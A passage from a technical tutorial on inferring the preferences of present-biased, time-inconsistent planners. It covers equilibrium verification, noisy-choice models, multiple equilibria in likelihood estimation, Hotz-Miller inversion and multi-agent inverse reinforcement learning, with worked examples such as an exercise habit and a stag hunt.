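If he uses a distant last period, he should move it several times, one period at a time, and compare the first choices. In the unpleasant task, horizons of 10 and 13 days give the same answer, so he also needs to try 11 and 12. He should also vary the value he assigns to the final state, because in the exercise habit example he would never find "always continue" by moving the horizon alone.

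He then needs to test each rule the runs produce by computing the most any self could gain by deviating alone. He holds the rule fixed for all later selves and computes the long-run value of every state. This step always converges when δ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, because it involves no choice. Next, he computes the choice value of every action in every state, including states the person never visits, and subtracts the choice value of what the rule prescribes. The largest difference is zero in an exact equilibrium.

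In Cao and Wang's example, a program that stops after a fixed number of passes returns one of two rules, depending on whether that number is odd or even. The largest gain from deviating is about 45 under one rule and about 1 under the other. In the true equilibrium, the largest gain is below 0.001, and this remaining gain comes from the noise in the planner's choices.

For a saving problem, he should run this test on a finer grid than the solver used and search over all permitted levels of saving. Otherwise he can miss a profitable deviation between the original grid points. Testing only the Euler equation is also not enough, because he can mistake a local peak for the best choice. He can then solve the problem again on finer grids. If the solver stops converging, he should keep the coarse solution, which may still pass the test.

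A small gain from deviating doesn't guarantee that the rule is close to an exact equilibrium. If the benefit of exercise is 1.22, a self who expects her successors to continue gains only 0.01 by quitting. A program with a tolerance of 0.02 would accept "always continue", although the only stationary equilibrium at that benefit is "always quit". The researcher should tighten the tolerance and check whether the program still accepts the rule.

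When no run passes, he should record a failure for that candidate instead of giving it a likelihood of zero. A zero would mean that the data rule out those utilities, but he doesn't know what those utilities predict. If many solver failures lie close to his best estimate, they may have determined that estimate.

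## Turning a solution into choice probabilities

To turn an equilibrium into choice probabilities, researchers usually apply the exponential formula to the choice values w(x, a). The probability that the person takes action a in state x is then

P(x, a) = exp(αw(x, a)) / Σ exp(αw(x, b)),

where the sum covers every action b available in x.

The choice probabilities depend only on differences between choice values. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, the planner takes the better one with probability 0.73 when α is 10 and 0.52 when α is 1. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling α, so choices alone can't determine both α and the scale of the utilities. Abbring and colleagues fix the amount of noise and measure utilities relative to it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) puts separate priors on α and the utilities.

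The researcher must also decide whether a sophisticated planner expects her later selves to choose noisily. The values she assigns to her options depend on what she expects those selves to do, so this assumption can change both her predicted behaviour and the utilities the researcher infers from her behaviour.

### What the planner expects of her later selves

In Skalse and Abate's Boltzmann-sophisticated model, the planner predicts that every later self will choose without noise, taking the best action or choosing evenly among tied ones, as in their canonical policy. The exponential formula then turns the resulting values into choice probabilities. All her selves choose in this noisy way, so she foresees her later preferences but wrongly expects her later selves to act on them without error.

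The planner of Evans and colleagues knows that her later selves will make errors, and how often.

In Abbring and colleagues' model, the noise is a random extra utility, or taste shock, rather than an error. Each action has a new shock each period, which the planner sees before she chooses but the researcher never sees. For example, she may skip the gym because she is unusually tired. The shocks are independent across actions and periods and have an extreme value distribution, so the choice probabilities follow the exponential formula exactly. Their standard deviation is about 1.28/α.

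For a β-δ planner, all these assumptions leave the equation for the choice value unchanged. They differ in the long-run value v that the solver passes back to earlier selves.

| Source of noise | Long-run value v(x) |
|---|---|
| Errors she doesn't foresee | u(x, a*) + δE[v(x′)] for the best action a* |
| Errors she foresees | the average of u(x, a) + δE[v(x′)] over all actions, weighted by P(x, a) |
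| Taste shocks | the same weighted average, minus (1/α) Σ P(x, a) ln P(x, a) |

If the shocks of all actions average zero, the extra term for taste shocks is the average shock of the action she chooses. It is positive because she tends to choose actions with favourable shocks.

Suppose that next period a planner without present bias will choose between rewards of 1 and 0, with α = 2. If she expects no noise, she values that choice at 1. If she foresees errors, she values it at 0.88, because she will take the worse option 12% of the time. If the noise comes from taste shocks, she values it at 1.06, because she will take the smaller reward only when she likes it better that day.

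If she foresees errors, she would therefore give up as much as 0.12 of next period's reward to have the worse option removed, but if she has taste shocks, she would give up 0.06 to keep it. Abbring and colleagues note that economists have taken people's willingness to restrict their own future choices as evidence of sophisticated present bias. But in a model with foreseen errors, a planner with no present bias may also be willing to restrict her future choices.

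### Inference with foreseen errors

Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting. Let U(s, a) be the immediate utility of action a in state s. The expected utility of that action, seen from n periods earlier, is

EU(s, a, n) = U(s, a)/(1 + kn) + E[EU(s′, a′, n + 1)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The probability of choosing a is proportional to exp(α EU(s, a, n)), with n = 0 when the planner actually chooses.

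The sophisticated and naive planners differ in how they predict a′. The sophisticated planner predicts a′ using a delay of 0, because the delay will be 0 when her later self acts, but she values the consequences of a′ at a delay of n + 1. The naive planner uses n + 1 for both, so she expects her later self to share her present preferences.

This naive planner also misjudges how noisy her choices will be. Suppose α = 2, k = 1, and her next self will choose between immediate utilities of 1 and 0. From one period earlier, the difference is only 0.5, so she predicts that she will take the better option with probability 0.73. When the time comes, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.88. Naive and sophisticated planners in this model therefore differ in their beliefs about noise as well as their beliefs about preferences.

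Evans and colleagues tested the model on short walks through a small town with two doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian cafe. A naive planner who prefers the cafe overall may take the shortest route there, pass a doughnut shop and stop for a doughnut instead. A sophisticated planner takes a longer route to avoid the shop. From such a walk, the program uses Bayesian inference over a grid of possible values to infer the utilities, the discount parameter k, α, the person's beliefs about which places are open, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount.

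Noise and time inconsistency can explain the same choices. From the naive planner's walk, the program infers that she is either naive or very noisy. In another example, the planner chooses doughnuts on two walks and the cafe on one. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and this rises if the researcher considers high noise less likely to begin with. A model without time inconsistency implies that she prefers doughnuts and that the visit to the cafe was an error.

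In three experiments, people interpreted the same kinds of walks.

| Experiment | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | rate explanations, knowing that the walker usually goes to the cafe | they gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation or avoiding it |
| 2 | 71 | write explanations, without knowing the walker's tastes or beliefs | false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency, as in the model |
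| 3 | 50 | judge which place the walker prefers after two visits for doughnuts and one to the cafe | 54% chose the cafe |

The third result is weaker than it looks. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, and the resulting interval includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, 7 points is one standard error, and the 95% margin is about 14 points. The experiments also test whether the program agrees with human observers, not whether either is right about the walker. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard.

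### Crossroads with noise

In Crossroads, the first self can go right for 1/2 now, or go left and let her next self choose between 1 immediately and about 2 one period later. A small change in that delayed reward makes the value of going left jump. The table gives the probability that the first self goes left when α = 10, if taste shocks average zero and stop when the problem ends.

| Delayed reward | Errors not foreseen | Errors foreseen | Taste shocks |
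|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 2.1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

If she doesn't foresee errors, the jump remains. Her probability of going left is 0.50 when the delayed reward is just below 2 and 0.84 when it is just above. The probability of 0.70 at exactly 2 comes from the tie-breaking rule.

If she foresees errors, the probability rises smoothly. At a reward of 1.9, the later self prefers to go right but goes left by mistake with probability 0.38. This mistake helps the first self, who values the delayed reward at 0.63 and the immediate one at 0.5, so it raises the value to her of going left from 0.5 to 0.55. At a reward of 2.1, the later self's errors hurt her, lowering the value of going left from 0.70 to 0.62.

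With taste shocks, the probabilities are higher because going left gives her a second choice, and so another chance of a favourable shock. At a delayed reward of 2, this chance is worth 0.069 to the later self and half as much to the first self. These values assume that shocks average zero. The standard extreme value distribution has a mean of about 0.58, which would make going left more attractive simply because it leads to another choice. The mean makes no difference in Abbring and colleagues' model, because the planner makes a choice in every period regardless of her earlier choices.

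The larger α is, the less foreseen errors smooth the jump. If the later self goes left with probability q, the first step left is worth 1/2 + q(R/3 − 1/2), where R is the delayed reward. At R = 2, the slope of this value is 1/6 + α/48, which is 0.375 when α is 10, 2.25 when α is 100 and 21 when α is 1,000. As α rises, the change in value around R = 2 approaches the original jump. With α = 100, the probability of going left at the first step is 0.52 at a reward of 1.9 and almost 1 at 2.1, so a researcher who tries rewards 0.1 apart would still see what looks like a jump.

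With more noise, the models can differ greatly. In the gym example with α = 1, the jump from 0.27 to 0.84 in the probability of buying a membership disappears if she foresees her errors. The probability is then 0.57 at an enjoyment of 31.9 and 0.59 at 32.1, so a researcher who sees her buy a membership learns almost nothing about which of these two values is right.

### What noise guarantees

If the problem has a last period, foreseen errors and taste shocks each give exactly one set of choice probabilities. The exponential formula assigns probabilities even when two actions have equal value, so no tie-breaking rule is needed. Each step of the backward induction is smooth, so the probabilities, and the likelihood built from them, change smoothly with the utilities. Skalse and Abate's model also gives unique probabilities, but they depend on the tie-breaking rule and can jump as the utilities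 change.

Even when the probabilities are unique, they may depend heavily on the last period. In the unpleasant-task example, doing the task costs 25, each day of delay costs 10, and the person must act by a deadline. The table shows the probability that she does the task on the first day if she foresees her errors.

| Deadline | No noise | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| day 8 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
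| day 9 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| day 10 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| day 11 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

Only if α is below about 0.54 does the effect of the deadline fade as the deadline gets further away, and at α = 0.1 it fades quickly. At α = 1, the probability that she acts on the first day keeps changing however distant the deadline is, because each extra day multiplies a small departure from the stationary solution by about −2.35. For example, the model predicts that moving the deadline from day 10 to day 11 makes her much more likely to act at once, whereas without noise the same move makes her wait.

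If there is no last period, noise guarantees only that a stationary solution exists, as Abbring and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3. Like Skalse and Abate, they prove existence by showing that some expected choice probabilities match the planner's response to them. Because taste shocks make that response continuous, Abbring and colleagues can use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

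With one state and two actions, we can plot the probability that the planner takes one of the actions against the probability she expects. The curve stays within the square between 0 and 1, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, at least once and possibly several times. The same argument works for foreseen errors if δ is below 1.

### The exercise habit with noise

The exercise habit shows that several solutions can remain. The person receives 1.5 in each period in which the habit is alive and pays 1 to keep it alive for the next, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Suppose she foresees that each later self will continue with probability p. The long-run value of entering a period with the habit is then

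v = (1.5 − p)/(1 − 0.9p),

and the current self continues with probability

1/(1 + exp(−α(0.45v − 1))).

In a stationary solution, this probability equals p.

| α | Probability of continuing in each stationary solution |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.96, 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.04, 0.81, 0.999996 |
| no noise | 0, 0.72, 1 |

With α = 2, she can't sustain the habit by being optimistic. If she expected all later selves to continue, she would continue with probability 0.92. But if she expected them to continue with probability 0.92, she would continue with probability 0.75, and if she expected 0.75, with probability 0.52. Repeating the calculation gives 0.41 and then 0.39, where it settles. With α = 10, a self who expects later selves to continue almost always continues, so the optimistic expectation is correct.

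The number of solutions changes from one to three at an α of about 3.95. Researchers often estimate α together with the utilities. If their search moves α from 3.9 to 4, the model goes from a single prediction of 26% to three predictions of 25%, 96% and 98%, and the researcher has to decide which solution the person plays.

Noise also changes how the result depends on the value assigned to a habit that survives the last period. With α = 2 and a long enough horizon, the probability of exercising in the first period is 0.39 whatever that value is. With α = 10, the probability is 0.04 if the value is below about 2.54 and close to 1 if it is above.

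If the planner doesn't foresee her errors, the noise doesn't affect the values, so the ambiguity remains at every α. Skalse and Abate define their model only for problems with a maximum length, but a researcher could apply the same idea to the values of "always continue" and "always quit". With α = 2, the planner would continue with probability 0.92 under the first set and 0.34 under the second.

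With taste shocks, the prediction also depends on what happens after the habit ends. If she has no further choices after quitting, she continues with probability 0.61 when α is 2. Part of the habit's value is then that she can decide each day whether she feels like exercising. If she still chooses every day between two equally good activities after quitting, the probability is 0.38, because quitting no longer takes away the benefit of choosing.

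With α = 10, both cases again have three solutions, at about 0.04, 0.74 and 1 if quitting ends her choices, and about 0.03, 0.84 and 1 if it doesn't. The second case has the structure of Abbring and colleagues' model, so that model can have multiple solutions, which their theorem does not rule out. The multiplicity depends on the habit linking one period to the next. Vieille and Weibull (2002), in *Uniqueness in Infinitely Repeated Decision Problems*, give conditions under which a decision that recurs forever, with nothing carried over between periods, has a unique solution even without noise.

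These assumptions affect the utilities a researcher infers. Suppose he observes that someone continues 60.8% of the time, knows α is 2, and knows everything else except the benefit of the habit.

| Assumption about noise | Inferred benefit per period |
|---|---|
| Errors not foreseen | 1.27 |
| Taste shocks, no choices after quitting | 1.50 |
| Errors foreseen | 1.83 |
| Taste shocks, daily choices after quitting | 1.85 |

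The largest estimate is almost half as large again as the smallest, although the behaviour, the discounting and α are the same.

The papers cited here offer little evidence about which assumption fits people best. Skalse and Abate treat that question as outside their paper's scope. Evans and colleagues didn't compare foreseen with unforeseen errors. Abbring and colleagues applied their model to households' margarine purchases, but they withheld the estimates because the data had not been cleared for release. Researchers without their own evidence should fit the data under more than one assumption and report how much the inferred utilities change.

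## Writing a likelihood when several equilibria remain

A likelihood needs a single probability for each observed choice, but with α = 10 the exercise habit model has three stationary solutions, in which the probability that a person continues is 4%, 81% or almost 100%.

Suppose a researcher wants to infer the cost of keeping the habit alive, which is really 1. He knows that the benefit is 1.5, β is 0.5, δ is 0.9 and α is 10, and that people foresee their errors. He watches 1,000 people decide for the first time whether to continue, and 40 of them do. All 1,000 are playing the 4% solution, but he doesn't know this.

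### Several predictions for one cost

If the cost is below about 0.85, the model has only one stationary solution, in which the person almost always continues. If it is above about 1.13, the only stationary solution is one in which she almost always quits. Between these values there are three. Different people may play different solutions, so a cost of 1 is compatible with any overall rate of continuing from 4% to almost 100%.

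Jovanovic (1989), in *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, analysed this problem for games in general. De Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, works through Jovanovic's simplest example. Two players each choose 0 or 1. A player who chooses 0 gets a payoff of 0. A player who chooses 1 gets a random payoff between −1 and 0, plus a bonus Δ, below 1, if the other player also chooses 1. Both choosing 0 is always an equilibrium. Both choosing 1 is also an equilibrium if neither player's random loss exceeds Δ, which happens with probability Δ². If the players choose the second equilibrium with probability λ when both exist, the probability that both choose 1 is λΔ².

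Suppose he sees this in a quarter of games. Then Δ could be 0.5 with λ = 1, 0.8 with λ = 0.39, or any other value from 0.5 to 1 with a matching λ. More games of the same kind would not identify Δ and λ, because he would still have one frequency and two unknowns.

Econometricians call such a model incomplete. Tamer (2003) showed in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* that a two-player model with several equilibria can still contain enough information to identify its parameters.

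### Choosing the equilibrium in advance

The simplest remedy is a rule for selecting one equilibrium, such as taking the limit of the finite-horizon solutions as the horizon grows. If a surviving habit is worth nothing at the end of the horizon, this rule gives the solution with the lowest probability of continuing, so the researcher would correctly estimate the cost at about 1.00.

A researcher could instead assume that people play the equilibrium that all their selves prefer. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (2017) proves that exactly one such equilibrium exists in a broad class of problems where a person chooses when to stop and collect a reward. The proof requires rewards that are never negative and a discount function with d(s)d(t) ≤ d(s + t) for all delays s and t. Hyperbolic and β-δ discounting both satisfy this inequality. Huang and Zhou (2021), in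 *A Time-Inconsistent Dynkin Game*, note that one equilibrium is rarely best in every state in game theory.

These conditions help because they lead earlier selves to agree with a later self's decision to wait. Suppose the planner stops in one equilibrium at a date when the reward is f, but in another waits t more periods for a reward of g. In the second equilibrium, the self at that date is willing to wait, so d(t)g ≥ f. A self s periods earlier values the later reward at d(s + t)g. This is at least d(s)d(t)g, which is at least d(s)f, the value she puts on the earlier reward, so she is also willing to wait. If g is a cost, the inequality between d(s + t)g and d(s)d(t)g reverses, and the argument fails.

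This happens in the unpleasant task, where the self on day 1 most wants the task done on day 2, but the self on day 2 would rather leave it until day 3. The discounting condition fails in the stopping problem from *Time Consistent Discounting*, where the planner counts only the current and next periods. This makes d(1) = 1 and d(2) = 0, so d(1)d(1) is larger than d(2). No equilibrium in either problem is best for every self.

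*Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (Huang and Zhou, 2017) constructs an optimal equilibrium when the state is one-dimensional and some regularity conditions hold. Other optimal equilibria may exist, but they can differ from this one only in limited ways.

The exercise habit's benefits arrive every period, so it isn't a problem of this kind, but all selves still prefer "always continue" to the other stationary equilibria. One selection rule therefore always picks the low solution, while the other always picks the high one.

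If the researcher assumes the high solution, the model predicts that at least 98% of people continue at any cost up to about 1.127. Just above that cost, the high solution disappears and the predicted share falls to 1.1%. Since only 4% of his sample continued, his estimate of the cost is about 1.13, just above the jump. At that estimate, the model predicts that 11 people continue, but 40 did. A poorly fitting estimate at the edge of a jump suggests that he may have selected the wrong equilibrium.

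The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If everyone plays the high solution, all 1,000 people continue. A researcher who assumes the low solution can fit these data almost perfectly with any cost below 0.85, and would wrongly rule out the true cost of 1.

De Paula cites the game theorist Roger Myerson's view that which equilibrium people play depends on their psychology and cultural background. Other economists argue that certain equilibria, such as efficient ones, are more likely. For a single person's selves, favoring the efficient equilibrium would mean assuming that she is good at trusting herself, which may be what a researcher wants to find out.

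### Estimating how common each equilibrium is

The researcher can instead estimate from the data what share of people play each equilibrium. Suppose half of his sample play the high solution and half the low one, so that 52% continue at the first choice. If he ignores the middle solution, he has two unknowns, the cost and the share playing the high solution, and many combinations of the two fit that 52%.

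| Cost | Low solution | High solution | Share playing the high solution | Of those who continue once, share who do so again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | almost 100% | 45% | 89% |
| 1.0 | 4% | almost 100% | 50% | 96% |
| 1.1 | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% | 99% |

All three rows predict the same first choices but different behavior afterward. If he also observes the second choice of each person who still has the habit, he can estimate both unknowns. Allowing for the middle solution would add a third unknown, so he would need to observe a third choice.

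If he overlooks the mixture and treats 52% as everyone's probability of continuing, he infers a cost of about 0.88, although the cost is 1 for both groups. The error also depends on how long he observes people, because those in the low equilibrium usually quit at once while those in the high equilibrium keep making choices. With up to ten choices per person, 91% of the choices he observes are to continue, and his estimate rises to about 1.07.

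He could detect the problem from the second choices. If everyone continued with probability 0.52, only 52% of those who continued once would do so again, instead of 96%. De Paula and Tang proved a related result for games in which the players' private information is independent. As de Paula explains, the players' actions are correlated across otherwise identical games only if different games are in different equilibria.

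But differences in taste can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the people have a cost of 0.8 and half a cost of 1, and everyone plays the low solution whenever more than one exists. People with the lower cost have only one solution and almost always continue, while the others continue 4% of the time. No realistic amount of data on these choices would distinguish this population from one in which everybody has a cost of 1 and half are optimistic about themselves. To tell the two populations apart, the researcher needs outside evidence about costs or an assumption that costs don't vary across people.

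The weights may also depend on people's circumstances. Bajari, Hong and Ryan, whose method de Paula describes, let the probability of each equilibrium vary with the payoffs through a small number of parameters. They need enough variation in the observed circumstances to have at least as many equations as unknowns, and they have to compute every equilibrium for each candidate set of payoffs. De Paula warns that assuming the wrong form for the weights is likely to distort the estimated payoffs too. Weights estimated before a policy change may no longer apply after it.

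### Bounds that need no selection rule

A more cautious researcher makes no assumption about selection and keeps every cost that fits the data under some weighting of the solutions. This leaves costs from about 0.85 to 1.13 if 52% of people continue at the first choice, and from about 1.00 to 1.13 if 4% do. At a cost of 1.1, for example, 1.4% of people continue in the low solution, so 4% would continue overall if about 2.6% of the population played the high solution.

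The interval is valid but may be too wide to be useful. Observing more people making the same first choice won't narrow it much, because its width comes mainly from not knowing the weights. Observing people under different circumstances can narrow it more. Suppose the researcher also observes people when the benefit is only 1.3. At the true cost, the model then has just one solution, in which people continue 1.6% of the time, whatever they did at a benefit of 1.5. Only a cost of 1 fits this rate, so the interval shrinks to a point.

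Tamer's proof uses the same idea. As de Paula explains, it relies on extreme circumstances in which one player's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, which leaves the other player with an ordinary choice problem. Ciliberto and Tamer found something close to this in the airline industry, where a long distance between two airports makes a route very unattractive to Southwest but slightly more attractive to the traditional carriers. Such circumstances can be rare, and estimates that rely on them become precise only slowly as the sample grows.

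The researcher can also use outcomes that are the same in every equilibrium. In some models of firms entering a market, the equilibria differ in which firms enter but not in how many, so economists have estimated those models from the number of entrants. Under Cao and Werning's conditions, whether a person saves or dissaves is the same in every equilibrium, so the researcher can write a likelihood for that outcome without a selection rule.

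### Starting from the observed choices

Multiple equilibria are a problem only when the researcher derives choices from utilities. If he already knows how often people choose each action, he can use those frequencies as the planner's expectations about her later selves and infer her utilities. Hotz and Miller introduced this method in 1993 for time-consistent planners, and economists have since extended it to games.

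Abbring and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that it gives a unique answer for a sophisticated planner. The researcher needs to know β, δ, the scale of the noise, the transition probabilities, the choice probabilities P(x, a), and the utility of one reference action o in each state. The proof has three steps.

He starts with the differences in choice value, which follow from the exponential formula:

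w(x, a) − w(x, o) = (1/α) ln[P(x, a)/P(x, o)].

He then finds the long-run values. With taste shocks that average zero, these satisfy

v(x) = u(x, o) + βδE[v(x′) | x, o] − (1/α) ln P(x, o) + (1 − β)δ Σ P(x, a) E[v(x′) | x, a],

where the sum covers all actions. Everything here except v is known, so he has one linear equation for each state. Because δ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. Finally, he recovers the remaining utilities from

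u(x, a) = w(x, a) − βδE[v(x′) | x, a].

He can follow these steps without knowing which equilibrium people are playing or what other equilibria exist. He also solves one set of linear equations for each pair of β and δ instead of solving the game for every candidate set of utilities. If the noise comes from foreseen errors, the same steps work with (1/α) Σ P(x, a) ln[P(x, a)/P(x, o)] in place of −(1/α) ln P(x, o).

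For the exercise habit, the steps reduce to a formula for the cost. If p is the observed probability of continuing, then

cost = [0.675 − 0.1(1 − 0.9p) ln(p/(1 − p))]/(1 − 0.45p).

| Observed probability of continuing | Inferred cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.14 |
| 4% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.92 |
| 52% | 0.88 |
| 81% | 1.00 |
| 98% | 1.13 |
| 99.9996% | 1.00 |

Each probability gives one cost, although three different probabilities give a cost of 1. If 40 out of 1,000 people continue, the estimated cost is about 1.00, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.03.

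The method requires everyone in the data to play the same equilibrium. The 52% row combines two groups, which is the mistake described earlier. Abbring and colleagues note that people may play different equilibria, in which case the researcher should estimate each person's choice probabilities before applying the paper's results. This takes many observations per person, which a habit that ends at the first lapse doesn't provide.

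Combining can also happen unintentionally. If few people face exactly the same benefit, the researcher has to smooth the choice probabilities across people with similar benefits. If people switch from one equilibrium to another at some level of benefit, the smoothed probabilities near that level average behaviour from both equilibria and match nobody's actual behaviour. De Paula reports simulations by Aguirregabiria and Mira in which such switches make two-step estimates perform poorly.

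Very rare actions also make the cost hard to estimate. In the high equilibrium, a person quits only about once in 268,000 choices. If the researcher sees 1,000 choices and no one quits, the logarithm in the formula is infinite. A common fix is to add half an observation to each count, which gives a cost of 1.09. With 10,000 choices and still no one quitting, the same fix gives 1.05, so the estimate depends on the sample size. The 1,000 choices support only an upper bound of about 1.12.

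Multiple equilibria become a problem again when the analyst predicts behaviour. Suppose he has correctly inferred a cost of 1 from people in the low equilibrium, and a subsidy is about to raise the benefit from 1.5 to 1.6. If people stay in the low equilibrium, the share who continue rises from 4% to 6.5%. If the subsidy makes them optimistic enough about their own future behaviour to move to the high equilibrium, the share rises to almost 100%. Above a benefit of about 1.79, the low equilibrium no longer exists, and the model predicts that nearly everybody continues.

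For any β and δ, Theorem 4 gives utilities that fit the choice probabilities perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the assumed discounting is right.

### When people finish an unpleasant task

The unpleasant-task example shows how much the choice of remedy can matter. Each day of delay costs 10, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. The researcher wants to infer the cost of doing the task, which is really 25. Of the 30 people he observes, ten finish immediately, ten after one day and ten after two.

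If each person follows one of the deterministic cycles, the longest possible delay is one day less than the gap between the selves who would act. Suppose each phase of the cycle is equally common. Delays of 0, 1 and 2 days then imply a gap of three days, so the cost is between 20 and 30. This inference is correct, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the phases are equally common. That assumption would be reasonable if people's deadlines varied by chance, but not if everyone had the same deadline, since they would then all finish on the same day.

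Without the equal weights, he can conclude only that the cost is at least 20. A cost of 45, for example, gives a gap of five days and possible delays of 0 to 4 days, but the model allows everyone to be in one of the first three phases, so 45 fits too. Giving each person the equilibrium that makes her behaviour most probable doesn't help, because every cost of at least 20 then gives each person's observed delay a probability of one, and the likelihood is flat over that range.

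He could instead assume that everyone plays the stationary mixed equilibrium. The probability of acting on any day is then 10 divided by the cost, and the average delay is the cost divided by 10, minus 1. The average delay in the data is one day, so he infers a cost of 20 and a daily probability of 0.5. But this equilibrium predicts that half of the people finish immediately and an eighth delay three days or more. The data are about 5,600 times as probable under the three equally common phases as under this equilibrium.

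He reaches the same figure of 20 if he applies Hotz and Miller's method to the combined data and assumes that behaviour is stationary. If he lets the probabilities vary by day, he finds that a third of people act on day 1, half of the rest on day 2, and everyone else on day 3. Someone who expected this of herself would face an average wait of 1.5 days if she didn't act on day 1, and would be indifferent only if the cost were 15. On day 2 she would face a wait of one day and be indifferent only if the cost were 10. No single cost fits both days, so he can infer that he has combined people in different equilibria.

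The cycles fit the data better than the mixed equilibrium, but their estimate is more sensitive to a single observation. If one more person takes three days, a cost between 20 and 30 becomes impossible under the cycles, and the estimate moves to between 30 and 40. Under the mixed equilibrium, the estimate rises only from 20 to about 20.6. A researcher who uses the cycles should therefore allow for some error in people's choices, even if he believes the errors are small.

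### Inferring rewards in games between several agents

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they infer the rewards of several interacting agents. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which rewards are consistent with an observed equilibrium. Their main example is the stag hunt. In this game, two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but a hunter who expects the other to hunt hare should hunt hare too.

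If an observer sees both hunters hunt stag, he learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The rewards for every other combination could be almost anything. They could even make stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does, in which case both hunting hare would not be an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi consider keeping only rewards under which all the equilibria of the true game remain equilibria. The observer would then have to know equilibria he has never seen, and computing even one is generally intractable.

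They turn instead to noisy choice, which they say guarantees a unique equilibrium, but it does so only if there is enough noise. In their example, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. If each expects the other to hunt stag with probability q, the expected payoff from stag exceeds that from hare by 4q − 1. With an inverse temperature of 5 for both hunters, the game has three noisy equilibria, as the exercise habit does. The probability of hunting stag is 0.8% in the first, 17% in the second and almost 100% in the third.

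Their example of recovering the rewards doesn't need uniqueness, because it starts from known choice probabilities, as Hotz and Miller's method does. One hunter hunts stag with probability 0.78 and the other with 0.89, because they differ in how noisily they choose. If the observer knows both noise levels and that the hunters have the same rewards, he gets two equations, which imply that stag is better by about 3 when the other hunts stag and that hare is better by about 1 when the other hunts hare. The general level of the rewards remains unknown.

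Without such symmetry, he can recover only each action's average reward over what the other agent does, because a reward depends on both agents' actions but each agent's behaviour provides only one number per action. Freihaut and Ramponi can recover rewards up to a constant if the agents are direct opponents and rewards are the sum of a part that depends on one agent's action and a part that depends on the other's.

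Inference about a sophisticated planner is easier in this respect. Her selves act one at a time and share one reward function, and each period's reward depends only on the state and the current self's action. Once the researcher fixes the reward of one action in each state, there are as many observed probabilities as unknown rewards, so Theorem 4 gives a unique answer.

Rare actions are a problem in both settings. Freihaut and Ramponi's upper bound on the number of observations needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest probability with which an agent takes any action. Halving Δ raises the bound sixteenfold.

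Two later papers report sets of rewards instead of single estimates. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) first estimates the players' choice probabilities and then finds all the rewards that are nearly consistent with them. It also bounds the distance between this set and the true set of feasible rewards for a given amount of data. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates the noise level together with the rewards. When the data can't determine both, it constructs a set that, with high probability, contains every feasible combination.

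Both papers deal with competitive games with noisy choice. When one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, such a game has only one equilibrium, so the observer has no selection problem. The selves who maintain an exercise habit are more like the stag hunters, whose game can have several equilibria. A researcher can borrow the idea of reporting a set but can't assume that everyone in the data is in the same equilibrium.

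## Checking whether the inferred utilities are stable

A set of utilities can fit a person's choices perfectly and still be wrong. The fit may depend on the values of β and δ that the researcher assumed. Other utilities may imply the same choices in the observed situation but different choices elsewhere. Even if the utilities are right, a change in circumstances may move the person to another equilibrium. Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve any of these problems.

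### Present bias and patience

Since any β and δ can fit the observed choice probabilities, the inferred utilities depend on which pair the researcher assumes. If 4% of people keep up the exercise habit and δ is 0.9, the researcher infers a disutility of 1.00 for a β of 0.5 and about 1.27 for a β of 0.7. A less present-biased person gives more weight to the habit's later benefits, so if she still rarely continues, the disutility must be higher.

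To learn about β and δ, he needs to see how people respond to a change that affects only the future. Suppose he also observes people with the same cost but a benefit of only 1.3. They receive the current benefit whether they continue or quit, so the lower benefit affects their choice only through later periods.

| β | δ | Cost inferred from the 4% | Predicted share who continue at a benefit of 1.3 |
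|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.66 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.7% |

Even if he knew the 4% exactly, he would need about 3,100 people at the lower benefit for the predictions for β = 0.5 and β = 0.7 to be two standard errors apart. He would need about 47,000 to tell β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 from β = 0.9 and δ = 0.5. Both pairs give the next period a weight of βδ = 0.45, so they differ only in the weight they give to later periods. He can learn little about that weight from people's choices, because hardly anyone keeps the habit for long.

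This comparison assumes that an action has the same current utility in two states that lead to different futures. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. In their margarine application, Abbring and colleagues assume that the utility of buying a brand today doesn't depend on the price of a rival brand, though that price may help a household predict future prices.

They show how such restrictions work in a problem with three periods. Measure utilities so that α = 1, and set the utility of a reference action to zero in every state. Now compare the log odds of some other action against the reference action in two states where its current utility is the same. In period 2, the difference in log odds is

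D₂ = βδM,

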